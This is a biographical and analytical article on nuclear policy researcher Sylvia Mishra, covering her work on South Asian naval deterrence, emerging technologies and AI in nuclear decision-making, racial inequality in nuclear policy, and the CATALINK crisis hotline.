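# Sylvia Mishra: career and work on nuclear policy, emerging technologies and AI

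## Education and early work on South Asian nuclear security

Sylvia Mishra is a nuclear policy researcher who studies how new technologies, particularly artificial intelligence (AI), change the risk of nuclear war. She is Director of Nuclear Policy at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit that brings technologists, policymakers and industry leaders together on security problems. IST's *On the Ground in Silicon Valley* listed her under this title in September 2026. Mishra started her career at New Delhi think tanks, working on defence ties between India and the United States, and turned to nuclear weapons policy in 2016.

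### Basic terms

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the would-be attacker that the response would do them more harm than the attack was worth. With nuclear weapons, the threat works only if enough of them would survive a surprise attack, or "first strike". A country that kept all its missiles in one place could lose them all in a single attack. This is the reason for the "triad" of nuclear forces on land, at sea and in the air. Kenausis (2020) explains in *Next Gen on Nukes and Tech* that the triad makes it less likely that an enemy could wipe out a country's ability to retaliate, known as its second-strike capability. This capability usually depends on submarines because they are hard to find.

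Strategic stability means that nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or to build up arms quickly. If two countries each have missile submarines that the other cannot find, their position is fairly stable, because neither could disarm the other. If one learns to track the other's submarines, the country being tracked has a reason to fire early in a crisis, before it loses its weapons, and to build more in peacetime.

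Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the sensors, links, command posts and procedures that connect a country's leaders to its nuclear weapons. For example, a satellite detects what looks like a missile launch, a command post checks the warning and passes it to the president, and a radio link carries any order to a submarine. A fault at the first step can trigger the later ones on a false alarm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2025) notes that NC3 is nicknamed the "fourth leg" of the American nuclear enterprise, after the three legs of the triad.

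Emerging and disruptive technologies are new technologies that may change how wars are fought or deterred, such as AI, cyber tools, hypersonic missiles and underwater drones that follow submarines. The scholarly roundtable *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* sets out three worries about them. First, non-nuclear weapons might cripple a country's ability to retaliate, which would tempt a state to strike first. Second, the technologies are spreading to more states, while classic theories of stability assumed two rivals. This matters for South Asia, where India plans against both China and Pakistan. Third, the technologies may affect how leaders think in a crisis, while the classic theories assumed rational decisions.

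### Education

Mishra has a BA in political science from Hindu College, part of the University of Delhi, and an MSc in international relations from the London School of Economics (LSE). She also has an MA in nonproliferation (the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading) and terrorism from the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California. Her European Leadership Network biography lists all three degrees. *Sylvia Mishra*, an entry in the third-party staff directory The Org, gives 2007 to 2010 for the BA, 2010 to 2011 for the LSE degree and 2017 for the Middlebury degree. These dates may also be wrong, because the entry still lists her under an old job title, deputy director.

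Some biographies list Mishra's LSE degree as international relations, while The Asia Foundation lists it as the history of international relations. Australia India Youth Dialogue's *Sylvia Mishra* gives her thesis subject as American relations with Iran under President Nixon from 1969 to 1972, which fits the second version. She also completed a course on international safeguards at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting used to check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons.

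In 2020 Kenausis described Mishra as a doctoral student in political science at George Mason University in Virginia. By September 2021 she was a doctoral researcher in defence studies at King's College London, working on nuclear strategy, as she told the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in *Around the Table with Sylvia Mishra* (2021). The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) biography, *Sylvia Mishra*, still lists the King's thesis as unfinished. The biography is fairly recent, since it gives her present title and IST was still calling her deputy director in July 2025.

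### From New Delhi to Monterey

Mishra's first jobs were in general foreign policy and security analysis. The Org lists her at Gold Mercury International in 2011, at the Global India Foundation, and then at Orkash, where she was an analyst for defence and homeland security from November 2012 to July 2013. From August 2013 to December 2014 she was a junior consultant at the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), a New Delhi think tank. She worked there for the Wadhwani Chair in India-US Policy Studies, a research programme.

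In 2015 she moved to the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a larger New Delhi think tank, and spent three years in its Strategic Studies Initiative under the foreign policy scholar C. Raja Mohan. She said in *Sylvia Mishra*, an interview for the website Women in Foreign Policy (Martinez, 2018), that she worked on defence and security ties between India and the United States and on American policy in the Indo-Pacific. She and Mohan also wrote a chapter for *Asia's Quest for Balance*, edited by Jeff Smith. She viewed US-Indian relations warmly and held that after 1991 the two countries overcame political burdens inherited from the Cold War and moved towards strategic alignment. Her early writing on nuclear weapons reflects the same outlook.

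In June 2016 Mishra went to Vienna for a meeting marking twenty years of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear test explosions but has never entered into force. She already worked in international security, but the meeting was her introduction to nuclear politics, she wrote in *A Happy Accident Turned into a Commitment* (2018), an essay for the Scoville Fellowship, which later took her to Washington. Two years later she gave Kenausis a less cheerful account of what was apparently the same trip. She said people had told her that nuclear weapons were a technical subject, dominated by men and beyond her grasp, and had asked her to pass the invitation to a male colleague. She refused and prepared hard for the meeting.

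At the meeting she met William Potter, director of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), a research and training centre at the Middlebury Institute in Monterey. She became a visiting fellow there, studying nonproliferation, disarmament and controls on strategic trade, and worked on projects about emerging technologies and about the test-ban treaty in South Asia. She also played the American delegate in a simulated preparatory meeting for a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Her time at CNS appears to have overlapped with her time at ORF, since The Org lists her at ORF until 2018 and The Asia Foundation's biography, written while she was in Monterey, lists both affiliations.

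She also joined the Nuclear Scholars Initiative of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The programme trains a small group of young professionals from the military, government, universities and think tanks.

### Nuclear weapons in the Indian Ocean

CSIS published Mishra's article on nuclear weapons at sea, subtitled "An Indian Perspective", on 18 April 2017. In CSIS's *Nuclear Weapons and Capabilities in the Indian Ocean*, Mishra starts by observing that competition in South Asia is moving out to sea, where India, Pakistan and China now face one another. She asks what might push that competition towards nuclear escalation, and whether it will draw India closer to the United States.

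Her case begins with China, which in 2015 flight-tested the JL-2, a submarine-launched missile with a range of up to 7,200 kilometres, enough to hit mainland India from Chinese waters. China was also sending nuclear-powered attack submarines into the Indian Ocean, officially to counter piracy. Mishra points out that such submarines are poorly suited to chasing pirates, so their presence feeds suspicion. China had passed missile technology to Pakistan and was about to supply it with eight diesel-electric submarines, which Indian strategists feared would help Pakistan close parts of the sea to the Indian navy. Some also thought China might use its bases in the South China Sea to project power into the Indian Ocean.

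Early in 2017, Pakistan tested the Babur-3, a submarine-launched cruise missile that could reportedly carry a nuclear warhead. Mishra doubts that Pakistan could manage a force of nuclear-armed submarines safely. After the military took power in 1999, the army chief had more influence than the navy and air force chiefs, which in her view left the command system unbalanced. She also questions whether Pakistan could communicate with its submarines reliably enough to maintain "negative controls", the measures that prevent an unauthorised launch. Pakistan's policy allows it to use nuclear weapons first against India, and Mishra thinks this policy and the weak chain of command are what make the force so worrying to India.

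Mishra argues that India should respond with missile submarines of its own. Under its no-first-use policy, India promises to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. This promise can deter an attack only if some Indian weapons would survive it, and submarines offer the best chance of that. She therefore sees India's Arihant-class submarines as supporting no first use. She rejects in one sentence the objection that these submarines and their K-4 missiles could destabilise the region, writing that there is "little merit" in it. She interprets the submarine programme in light of India's 2015 maritime strategy, which put deterrence ahead of war fighting.

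India and the United States were already discussing American access to Indian bases in return for weapons technology, and planned talks on anti-submarine warfare (finding and destroying submarines). Mishra ends the article by recommending that they develop this cooperation into a shared capability between their navies.

The argument from survivability is standard deterrence theory and sound as far as it goes, but it also applies to Pakistan. If hidden submarines steady India's position by making a first strike against it pointless, Pakistani submarines should have some of the same effect. Mishra would presumably reply by pointing to Pakistan's command problems and its first-use policy. These are real differences, but the article does not address how India would keep control of its own submarines on long patrols. A Pakistani journal article, *India’s Undersea Nuclear Deterrence Impact on Indian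 Ocean Region’s Strategic Stability*, argues instead that India tilted the balance by taking nuclear weapons to sea and that Pakistan had to respond.

Pakistan's motives are also disputed. Mishra reports that India sees Pakistan's programme as a bid for technological and strategic parity. *Murky Waters*, a 2015 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, traces it mainly to Pakistan's fear of falling behind in non-nuclear forces. According to the study, Pakistan wants to spread low-yield nuclear weapons across different vessels so that an enemy would have less reason to attempt a preemptive strike. If that is right, an Indian navy strengthened with American help might lead Pakistan to rely more on nuclear weapons.

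This matters for the anti-submarine cooperation that Mishra recommends, because a navy that gets better at finding submarines threatens the forces whose survival is supposed to keep a crisis calm. A crew hunting an ordinary submarine also may not know whether it carries nuclear missiles. Eight years later, Stimson Center's *Nuclear Ambiguity in the Indian Ocean* (2025) warned that some conventional naval operations could accidentally cause nuclear escalation, because India and Pakistan have not made their intentions and capabilities at sea clear. Officials marked the launch of the second of the eight Chinese submarines in March 2025. Mishra's concern about misperception has held up better than her confidence that Indian submarines and American help would solve the problem.

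### Technology enters the work

The 2017 article covers missiles, submarines and the people who command them, but not AI or cyber tools. The biography that the Australia India Youth Dialogue published while she was at ORF includes American policy in the Asia-Pacific and foreign and defence policy among her interests, but not technology. The phrase "disruptive technologies" first appears in The Asia Foundation's biography, which is undated but must be from about 2017 or early 2018, because she was at CNS and had not yet moved to Washington. By later in 2018, the phrase had become "emerging and disruptive technologies" in Policy Forum's *Sylvia Mishra*.

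In March 2018 Mishra joined the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and other mass-casualty dangers, as a Scoville Fellow. The fellowship places people early in their careers with peace and security organisations. At NTI she worked on a project to strengthen the NPT and studied whether unmanned underwater vehicles, or underwater drones, would make submarines easier to find. The study followed from her Indian Ocean article, in which she had argued that India's deterrent depended on submarines' ability to hide.

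Her stated aims were changing too. In her 2018 essay for the Scoville Fellowship, she wrote of reducing the danger that accident, miscalculation, cyber interference or terrorism would lead to nuclear use. She was troubled that the United States kept nearly half of its roughly 2,000 deployed nuclear weapons on "hair-trigger alert", ready for launch at very short notice, because that raises the chance of a mistaken launch. Still, she told Martinez the same year that she hoped to influence American policy towards Southern Asia.

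In January 2019 the Washington think tank New America (2019) named Mishra one of ten fellows in an eight-week exchange between India and the United States. The Ford Foundation funded the exchange, and ORF was the Indian partner. Her project was on how the two countries might shape the uses of civilian drones.

Later that year she joined the first group in the Accelerator Initiative of the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, an American policy organisation. The programme supports women, and now also nonbinary people, who are early in careers in nuclear, security or technology policy, according to the Stanley Center's *Accelerator Initiative*. In her paper for the programme, "Emerging Technologies and Strategic Stability in South Asia", she argued that combining new technologies with strategic weapons would lower the threshold for nuclear use, leave leaders less time to decide, and set off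 a chain of competition among China, India and Pakistan. Kenausis reports this as a causal claim, but her short interview with Mishra includes none of the evidence for it. The Stanley Center planned to publish the papers in summer 2020.

Mishra was also finishing a report on social media in the Pulwama-Balakot crisis of February 2019, when a suicide bombing in Indian-administered Kashmir led to an Indian air strike inside Pakistan. She wanted to know whether social media restrains governments in such a crisis or pushes them towards war.

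Alongside these posts, Mishra worked to bring more women into the field. From 2018 she helped lead the working group on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear policy at Women of Color Advancing Peace and Security, a professional network. She told Martinez that 901 of the 1,226 registered diplomats at the 2015 NPT review conference were men.

Mishra wrote *‘Directing Doomsday’* for a general audience during the COVID-19 lockdowns, and CSIS published it in July 2020. The article uses films to explain how nuclear accidents happen. Mishra uses Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), which centres on a Soviet "doomsday device", to introduce a current dispute about AI in nuclear command. Some scholars warn against handing nuclear decisions to machines in advance, because a machine may pursue a pre-set goal relentlessly. Others think the United States may need an automated, AI-based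 response because new weapons leave leaders so little time. *Fail Safe*, also from 1964, shows the danger of trusting machines too much when an errant message sends American bombers towards Moscow.

Mishra does not formally take a side. She considers American NC3 "robust, reliable and resilient" but under new strain from technology, and asks whether machines are ever infallible and whether anyone can rule out human error. She also notes that in both films the president spends much of the crisis on the hotline to Moscow, trying to prevent a war that neither government ordered. Four months later, in November 2020, she began working on new technologies and nuclear decisions at the European Leadership Network.

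## Technological complexity: work at the European Leadership Network

The European Leadership Network (ELN) is a London-based network of nearly 300 past, present and future European leaders that publishes security research and presses governments to act on it. Mishra joined as New Tech Nuclear Officer. Only The Org gives a start date, November 2020, and it lists her as Policy Advisor from the beginning. ELN's own reports list her as New Tech Nuclear Officer by 15 January 2021 and still a year later.

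The European Leadership Network biography, which lists her as a Policy Advisor, was written after IST became her main employer, so it probably dates from August 2022 or later. As an advisor, she briefed ELN's leaders and senior government figures on how new technologies affect national security, strategic stability and transatlantic relations. The IST biography now describes the ELN role in the past tense, but none of the biographies includes an end date.

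### Several technologies at once

In 2020 the European Leadership Network (ELN) began a project on what happens when many new technologies change quickly and affect the same nuclear decision. ELN's *Nuclear and New Technologies* page calls this "technological complexity". Most research on new technologies and nuclear weapons had covered how a single technology, such as AI or space weapons, would affect deterrence. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reviewed the existing literature for the project, the Council on Strategic Risks worked on methods for decision-makers, and the Arms Control Association worked on arms control. The German foreign ministry and several foundations funded the project.

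The combination might matter because each problem can get in the way of solving the others. Suppose a country's radar picks up a fast, manoeuvring missile, and nobody can tell where it is going or whether it carries a nuclear warhead. The president could ask for satellite confirmation and telephone the rival leader. Now suppose that hackers have also broken into the satellite network, and that a fake video is circulating in which the rival leader announces an attack. Officials could normally check the satellites against other sensors and ask the rival government whether the video was genuine, but with a missile in the air they may not have time for either. The intrusion and the video also make it much harder to find out what the missile is.

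ELN tried out a harsher version on 15 January 2021, in an online workshop with the Oracle Partnership, a forecasting company. The participants included Curtis Scaparrotti, a former NATO supreme commander in Europe; Franklin Miller, a former White House official; and Andrey Kortunov, who ran a Russian foreign policy think tank. They played the members of a nuclear decision group in a Western-style democracy under attack from a nuclear-armed autocracy.

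In *Nuclear weapons decision-making under technological complexity*, Kubiak, Mishra and Stacey (2021) describe one way the crisis could go. An unknown group causes a satellite collision, and the debris knocks out much of the world's space capability. Both sides launch barely tested drones to replace the lost sensors. The drones send back so much information that leaders need AI to sort it, and then malware corrupts the AI. The drones lose contact with their operators and carry on by themselves. When the leaders try to talk to the enemy, they find several convincing deepfakes of the enemy leadership, all able to hold a rational conversation.

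The organisers built this as a worst case, so it illustrates how control might fail but not how likely that is. Some participants thought the greatest danger was nuclear use through misreading or miscalculation, probably as a conventional war escalated, rather than a deliberate strategic attack. Some also worried that non-strategic nuclear weapons, which are meant for regional wars, may be harder to shield from the effects of new technologies. Kubiak and colleagues suggest that if governments cannot protect decisions about these weapons, they may have to consider "removing the risk altogether", which seems to mean giving the weapons up.

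### The March 2021 workshop

ELN and the German foreign ministry held a larger closed-door workshop on 22 and 23 March 2021, with 78 people on the first day and 69 on the second. Mishra wrote the summary with Katarzyna Kubiak, who led the project, and Graham Stacey, a retired British officer who had been chief of staff of NATO's transformation command. They did not attribute views to individuals, so the summary's conclusions are not necessarily Mishra's own.

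The organisers assumed that keeping new technologies out of nuclear decisions was nearly impossible. They asked how governments could reduce the risks, what they could learn from commercial users, and whether the same technologies could help with arms control.

The participants thought the speed of hypersonic weapons was a smaller problem than the uncertainty they add. Mishra, Kubiak and Stacey (2021) report in *New technologies, complexity, nuclear decision making and arms control* that these weapons do not reach their targets especially quickly compared with existing intercontinental missiles. The uncertainty is greatest when the same missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, because a country that cannot tell which is coming may assume the worst and feel pressure to use its own weapons before it loses them.

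The participants discussed banning hypersonic boost-glide weapons, which are launched on a rocket and then glide and manoeuvre towards the target. They doubted that the United States and Russia would accept limits on a technology that was still developing. Russia also regards these weapons as its answer to missile defences in Europe, so a ban might have to cover those defences too.

The session on commercial users compared nuclear decisions with finance, where executives also face too much information and high stakes. The comparison is useful for training but limited, since a bank can recover from a bad trade. Biotechnology companies offered a closer parallel. They use AI and automation on valuable production lines and must protect them from intrusion and sabotage, much as governments must protect NC3.

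#### What the workshop said about AI

All participants agreed that losing human control over nuclear decisions could be disastrous, but they disagreed about whether people could keep it. Several considered a human in the loop essential, meaning that a person must take part in any action that informs or carries out a decision on nuclear use. Some worried, however, that people would be unable to keep up with the flow of information. Some wanted the nuclear powers to agree to keep AI out of nuclear decisions altogether. Others expected automation at every step and put their hopes in close teamwork between people and machines.

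The disagreement is partly about what human control means. A president who has two minutes to approve a recommendation from software is formally in control, but may have no way to question it. Mishra and colleagues mention automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which would make this worse. A rule that requires a person to be present must therefore also give that person enough time and independent information to disagree. The workshop's proposals have a similar aim: more training and practice for leaders, and closer contact between them and the people who design the technology.

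Some workshop participants also defended AI. Analysts who monitor weapons programmes were already using image-search software to spot missile transports and other suspicious military activity. They had once struggled to find information but now had far too much of it. Software could sort it, while people chose the questions and curated the data.

#### Proposals for arms control

The participants wanted the United States and Russia to hold regular talks on strategic stability, and the United States and China to hold similar ones. They also wanted the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT to discuss their nuclear postures. In February 2021 the United States and Russia had extended New START, the treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, by five years, which gave them some time for these discussions.

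The most concrete proposal was for states to agree not to carry out massive cyberattacks on each other's nuclear and conventional command systems. Another was for governments to avoid "entanglement", where nuclear and conventional forces share equipment, as far as possible. If one satellite serves both, an attack meant to blind an army may look like preparation for a nuclear strike. The participants also wanted companies involved, since private firms develop much of the technology and criminals or terrorists might obtain it. The summary mentions CATALINK, a resilient hotline, as an example of technology that could build trust.

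These proposals are sensible, but the cyber pledge would be hard to verify. The tools the workshop discussed can spot missile transports or keep tamper-proof records of nuclear material, but they cannot show that a government has no malware hidden in a rival's command system. States might still find a pledge worthwhile because it would make clear that such an attack is unacceptable, but they would have to rely more on each other's restraint than on inspection.

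### Is complexity more than a list of risks?

ELN's report on the January 2021 workshop called technologies acting in combination "a distinct problem". The most careful examination of that idea is Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky's *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies* (2022). All three worked at Lawrence Livermore, and they thank Mishra, among others, for comments on earlier drafts.

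Their study follows a regional war between nuclear-armed states through five decisions:

- whether to make nuclear threats or signals
- whether to use nuclear weapons first, in a limited way
- how to answer a limited nuclear attack
- whether to widen the nuclear strikes
- whether to begin an all-out nuclear war

At each point, they ask how the technologies likely to matter between 2025 and 2030 would change what a leader knows, how well the leader can deliberate and control the forces, and which option looks best.

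Part of the answer supports ELN. A country might have AI that finds targets, hypersonic missiles with low-yield nuclear warheads, and cyber and anti-satellite weapons that can disable an enemy's defences. Early in a war, this combination might tempt its leader to strike first. If the enemy has already used a nuclear weapon, the same combination might allow a smaller and more precise response than would otherwise be possible. Scoring each technology's danger separately would miss this, because the effect depends on the combination and on the stage of the war.

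The technologies also depend on one another. Software that advises a leader is of little use once the sensors that supply its data are lost. Some cyber weapons work only once, so a country that uses them early cannot use them later.

However, the study gives no general reason to think that complexity makes nuclear war more likely. Durkalec and colleagues write that every hypothesis about these disruptive effects "generates a counter-hypothesis". Better surveillance might reassure a frightened leader or make a reckless one overconfident. Politics, military aims, fear and anger may matter more than any technology. Some evidence also suggests that people can resist pressure from machines. In the late 1970s, technical errors in the United States several times produced false signs of a large surprise attack, and American commanders held conferences to decide what to do.

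The idea of "complexity" explains more than a list of separate risks because it shows how one failure can disable the remedy for another. It does not establish whether the total risk has gone up, so it cannot by itself support the suggestion by Kubiak and colleagues that nuclear risk is plausibly higher in this century than ever before. The idea is most useful for designing tests. An exercise that simulates the failure of only the satellites, or only the computer network, will not reveal how leaders cope when both fail. Durkalec and colleagues therefore recommend that governments include combinations of technologies in their nuclear exercises and in reviews of their nuclear forces.

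The ELN continued this work after Mishra left. At a workshop in October 2024, it explored whether experimental AI prototypes could improve decisions and reduce risk (European Leadership Network, *Technological complexity and risk reduction*, 2024). Damaj's *Technological complexity and risk reduction* (2025) discusses digital twins, computer models that mirror a real system.

### Who takes part in nuclear policy

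Mishra continued to work on diversity in the nuclear field during these years. In her September 2021 interview with CNAS, she said that nuclear problems require "deeper and de-siloed thinking" and a variety of perspectives. The case for the complexity project is similar, but concerns technologies rather than people. She had joined Women of Color Advancing Peace and Security (WCAPS) to promote the views of women of colour and underrepresented communities on weapons of mass destruction. She and Bonnie Jenkins, the ambassador who founded WCAPS, edited a volume of policy papers by 20 women on health security and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear policy. Sources differ on whether she chaired or co-chaired the WCAPS working group on these weapons; she called herself co-chair.

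The interview also shows how her earlier interests led to the ELN work. Mishra said that working in New Delhi, London and Washington had made her look at competition between great powers, and then at how combining new technologies with strategic weapons shifts the balance between rival states. She still believed that India and the United States had a special role in shaping the century's geopolitics. She advised newcomers to persevere through the hard early years, publish their research and help those who come after them.

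Her fullest statement on exclusion is *Racial Inequalities and Nuclear Policy* (Mishra and Amir, 2022), written with Wardah Amir, also of WCAPS. Mishra and Amir argue that governments repeatedly imposed the harms of nuclear weapons on people who had no say. They write that in the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission chose not to improve the ventilation in uranium mines where many Navajo men worked, so that it could study the effects of radiation. The Soviet Union carried out 456 tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where health authorities estimate that fallout reached up to 1.5 million people. France tested in Algeria, and Britain in Australia near First Peoples communities.

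Mishra and Amir see a similar inequality in the NPT, which recognises only countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. This makes Britain a legitimate nuclear power under the treaty, but not India and Pakistan, its former colonies. They want all nuclear-armed states to be judged as "violators" of international norms. They also call on India, Pakistan and North Korea, along with the five recognised powers, to stop building new delivery systems. This is a change from Mishra's 2017 article, which recommended that India build up its missile submarines. The paper does not mention her earlier position, and because it is co-authored, it may not reflect either writer's views exactly.

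The evidence on testing and mining is the strongest part of the paper. Mishra and Amir are less convincing when they treat the use of atomic bombs on Japan and not Germany as a sign of racism, because Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first atomic test. They also argue that more diverse groups would assess threats better and pay more attention to the people policies harm. This is plausible, especially for choices such as where to test, but the paper offers little evidence that such groups have made different nuclear decisions.

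Mishra and Amir also question whether the American president alone should be able to order a nuclear strike, and suggest a more inclusive process. But consulting more people takes time, and new weapons may leave less of it, which is the problem ELN was studying. This objection is strongest when missiles are already on their way. A decision to use nuclear weapons first usually allows more time, so wider consultation would be easier in that case.

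In January 2022 Mishra became the Janne E. Nolan Nuclear Security Fellow at the Truman Center for National Policy in Washington, while keeping her ELN post. The fellowship was to focus on diversity, equity, inclusion and justice in nuclear policy. The Truman Center (2022) announced that she would publish a white paper, hold expert roundtables and teach an introductory nuclear course to members of its sister organisation. The Truman Center's *Inclusive Nuclear Security* page includes a report by a later Nolan fellow, Jessica Sleight, but no white paper by Mishra. According to The Org, she left the fellowship in August 2022 and joined IST the same month. The Truman Center announced another Nolan fellow, Lily Wojtowicz, that September.

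## Nuclear risk reduction and crisis hotlines

Mishra joined IST as Senior Nuclear Policy Associate in August 2022. *IST Announces Addition of Research Staff* (1 August 2022) mentions her experience in nuclear strategy, South Asian security and new technologies. At ELN, she had studied how several technologies at once could confuse leaders in a crisis. Much of her work at IST has been on a possible remedy, a hotline that would let those leaders keep talking.

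After the move, she was still an adviser to ELN and a nonresident fellow at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Stimson now lists her as a former fellow, which is probably right, although IST's biography and the one beneath Stimson's own listing still describe the role as current. Mishra was also a research fellow at Harvard University's Belfer Center, probably in 2023, but neither biography gives a year.

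### Risk reduction, arms control and disarmament

Nuclear risk reduction makes nuclear use by mistake, misreading or escalation less likely, without requiring anyone to give up a weapon. For example, if a country warns its rival before a missile test, the rival's radar operators are less likely to mistake the test for an attack. Disarmament, by contrast, gets rid of nuclear weapons, and arms control limits them, as New START did by capping the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed warheads each.

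Definitions of nuclear risk reduction vary. A 2020 paper from the Italian think tank IAI includes making weapons safer and keeping nuclear materials from terrorists. Mishra adopts a definition that covers any action, statement or agreement "which reduces the risk of use of a nuclear weapon". Taken literally, this would include destroying the weapons, but her examples are narrower: better crisis communications, more transparency, and codes of conduct for new military technologies.

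### The article for APLN

The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament (APLN) brings together political, military and diplomatic leaders from across the region. It works on security problems, particularly nuclear risks, according to one of its papers, Stefanovich's *Great Power Risk Reduction Measures and Lessons* (2022). Mishra wrote an article for APLN while at IST, but none of her biographies lists a post there.

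Mishra wrote the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *The Nuclear Risk Reduction Approach* after the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and the other members promise not to build nuclear weapons. The article starts from the growing divide between these two groups. Disarmament has stalled, nuclear-armed states are modernising their weapons and relying on them more, and arms control is fading. Russia's war in Ukraine has made agreement even harder.

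She then argues that the treaty's members can start with preventing nuclear use, because they all want that, whatever they think about disarmament. Practical measures would make a crisis less likely to escalate. They would also get the five powers used to working together, which might make disarmament possible later.

Mishra saw some support for this at the conference. The American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said the United States wanted secure communications channels among the nuclear powers. The Stockholm Initiative, a group of states without nuclear weapons, proposed that the nuclear powers reaffirm their past commitments and agree to a process for following up on them. Russia blocked the final document, but the draft had called for "crisis-proof communication lines and risk reduction centres". Mishra compares this proposal to CATALINK, IST's proposed hotline for the leaders of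 all nuclear-armed states, and concludes that such a line should be part of any serious risk-reduction programme.

The article makes a better case for crisis communications in general than for CATALINK. A government can endorse a phrase in a draft without committing to much, and better two-way hotlines would also fit that phrase. The NPT is also an awkward forum for building a hotline for everyone, because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it.

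#### The disarmament objection

Sri Lanka and other states without nuclear weapons objected at the conference that risk reduction cannot replace disarmament and should not become an "end in itself". They suspected that the nuclear powers were offering it to make up for slow progress on disarmament. The worry is reasonable, because if hotlines make nuclear arsenals seem safe enough to live with, governments may feel less pressure to reduce them.

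Mishra replies that the two aims are compatible, and that risk reduction is the "logical prelude" to disarmament because it builds trust. The first claim is convincing because a hotline does not stop anyone from dismantling warheads, and it could prevent a war in the meantime. The claim that risk reduction leads to disarmament is much less certain, and she gives no example of this in the article. In the APLN article she also credits the treaty with making the world safer, a gentler view than in her 2022 paper with Wardah Amir, where they criticised it as unequal.

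Later events have not settled the argument in her favour. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that spring's NPT review conference also ended without agreement. Support for risk reduction still grew, with 50 countries backing a Swiss statement in favour of it. The IST commentary *RevCon Ended Without Consensus. Risk Reduction Did Not* (2026) says that risk reduction is no substitute for disarmament. But it also describes risk reduction as gaining ground as a "viable alternative" while disarmament is stuck, which is close to what the critics feared.

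### How CATALINK would work

CATALINK came out of meetings that IST held at Stanford University in 2019, three years before Mishra joined. The Nautilus Institute (2020) and two partner organisations described the system in a joint study. It consists of a messaging device called the Puck, an interface called the Broker, and a backup network called the Resilient Omni Frequency Crisis Communications System (ROCCS).

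If the leaders of India and China wanted to use IST's hotline system, they would first have to exchange encryption keys in person. Each government would build its own equipment from IST's published design, using parts from suppliers it trusts. In a crisis, the Indian prime minister would type a text message on the Puck and choose its recipients. The Broker would send the message over ordinary links if they still worked. Otherwise, it would travel through ROCCS, a mesh network that passes messages from point to point over several frequencies and can route them around damage. The message would arrive within minutes, and only the chosen recipients could read it.

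The keys would make it hard for an outsider to fake a message, which matters now that AI can imitate a leader's voice and face, but they could not show that the sender was telling the truth. IST's *About CATALINK* explains that the design is simple so that governments can check every line of code. IST also plans to use mathematical proofs to catch design errors and to invite hackers from around the world to try to break in.

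CATALINK would mainly add connections that existing hotlines lack. The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 possible pairs, some of which have no direct line between their leaders or their militaries. No existing hotline lets several of these states communicate together. CATALINK would leave the existing lines in place and be separate from each country's NC3.

Its biggest difficulty is political. Leaders who refuse to exchange keys cannot use the system, and they may need it most. Rival governments would also have to share the ownership and upkeep of ROCCS. IST's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) treats this preparation as a benefit because it would give adversaries a reason to talk in peacetime. The brief also says a global hotline would need support from most nuclear-armed states. IST thinks a smaller group could still benefit, which is easier to defend because two rivals with no secure line would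 gain from having one even if nobody else joined.

### The London workshop

On 3 and 4 May 2023, IST held a workshop in London on how leaders communicate in nuclear crises. The participants included policymakers, diplomats, scholars and engineers from the United States, Britain, France, China, Russia, India, Pakistan and other countries. Mishra and her colleague Alexa Wehsener published the findings that July in *Strengthening Resilience in 21st Century Crisis Communications*, which reports that all the participants agreed that existing channels were inadequate.

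Informal diplomacy sometimes relies on WhatsApp or Signal. These apps are usually on personal phones, which hackers can break into, and a cyberattack could take down the mobile networks. A message on an everyday app also lacks the weight of a hotline call, whose use alone conveys urgency.

Some participants thought military hotlines often worked better than political ones because lives were immediately at stake. They cited the line that American and Russian forces used to avoid clashes in Syria. Some therefore wanted commanders to have CATALINK as well, while others wanted to limit it to heads of state.

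On the second day, the participants worked through two fictional crises, one between the United States and China over Taiwan and one involving China, India and Pakistan. They were reluctant to recommend military strikes, but broadly agreed on moving forces into the region to show resolve. A rival could easily read such a move as preparation for an attack, so the side making it would need a way to explain what it was doing.

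They disagreed about whether leaders should use CATALINK early or only as a last resort. Some also worried that a line shared by several parties would make messages less clear. For example, a promise to defend an ally might reassure the ally but alarm a rival reading the same text.

The participants made several proposals:

- update existing hotlines first, including the one between the foreign secretaries of India and Pakistan
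- work out specific situations in which leaders would use CATALINK
- train leaders who may not know which channels they have
- consider giving access to states without nuclear weapons, since a nuclear crisis would probably involve some of them
- make sure that Western governments do not run the system alone

They also asked whether civilians or the military would control it. Most thought political agreement had to come first and suggested pausing the technical discussion. Wehsener and Mishra put more emphasis on continuing the technical work, because political disputes could otherwise delay everything. Both positions have merit, but a finished device is of little use if no government has agreed to answer it.

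The report is good evidence of what worried this group but weaker evidence of demand for CATALINK, because IST develops the system and the Swiss and German governments, which fund it, also sponsored the workshop. All the participants agreed that CATALINK could help as an addition to existing lines, but that does not mean their governments would agree to install it.

### Would leaders use it?

Some of the London participants suspected that certain governments do not want open channels, because they gain from keeping their rivals afraid. Several also pointed out that a country that has already decided to attack is unlikely to reveal its intentions on a hotline. After Russia invaded Ukraine, an opinion article in The Hill similarly argued that risk reduction tools mostly address misunderstandings, while President Putin was escalating on purpose.

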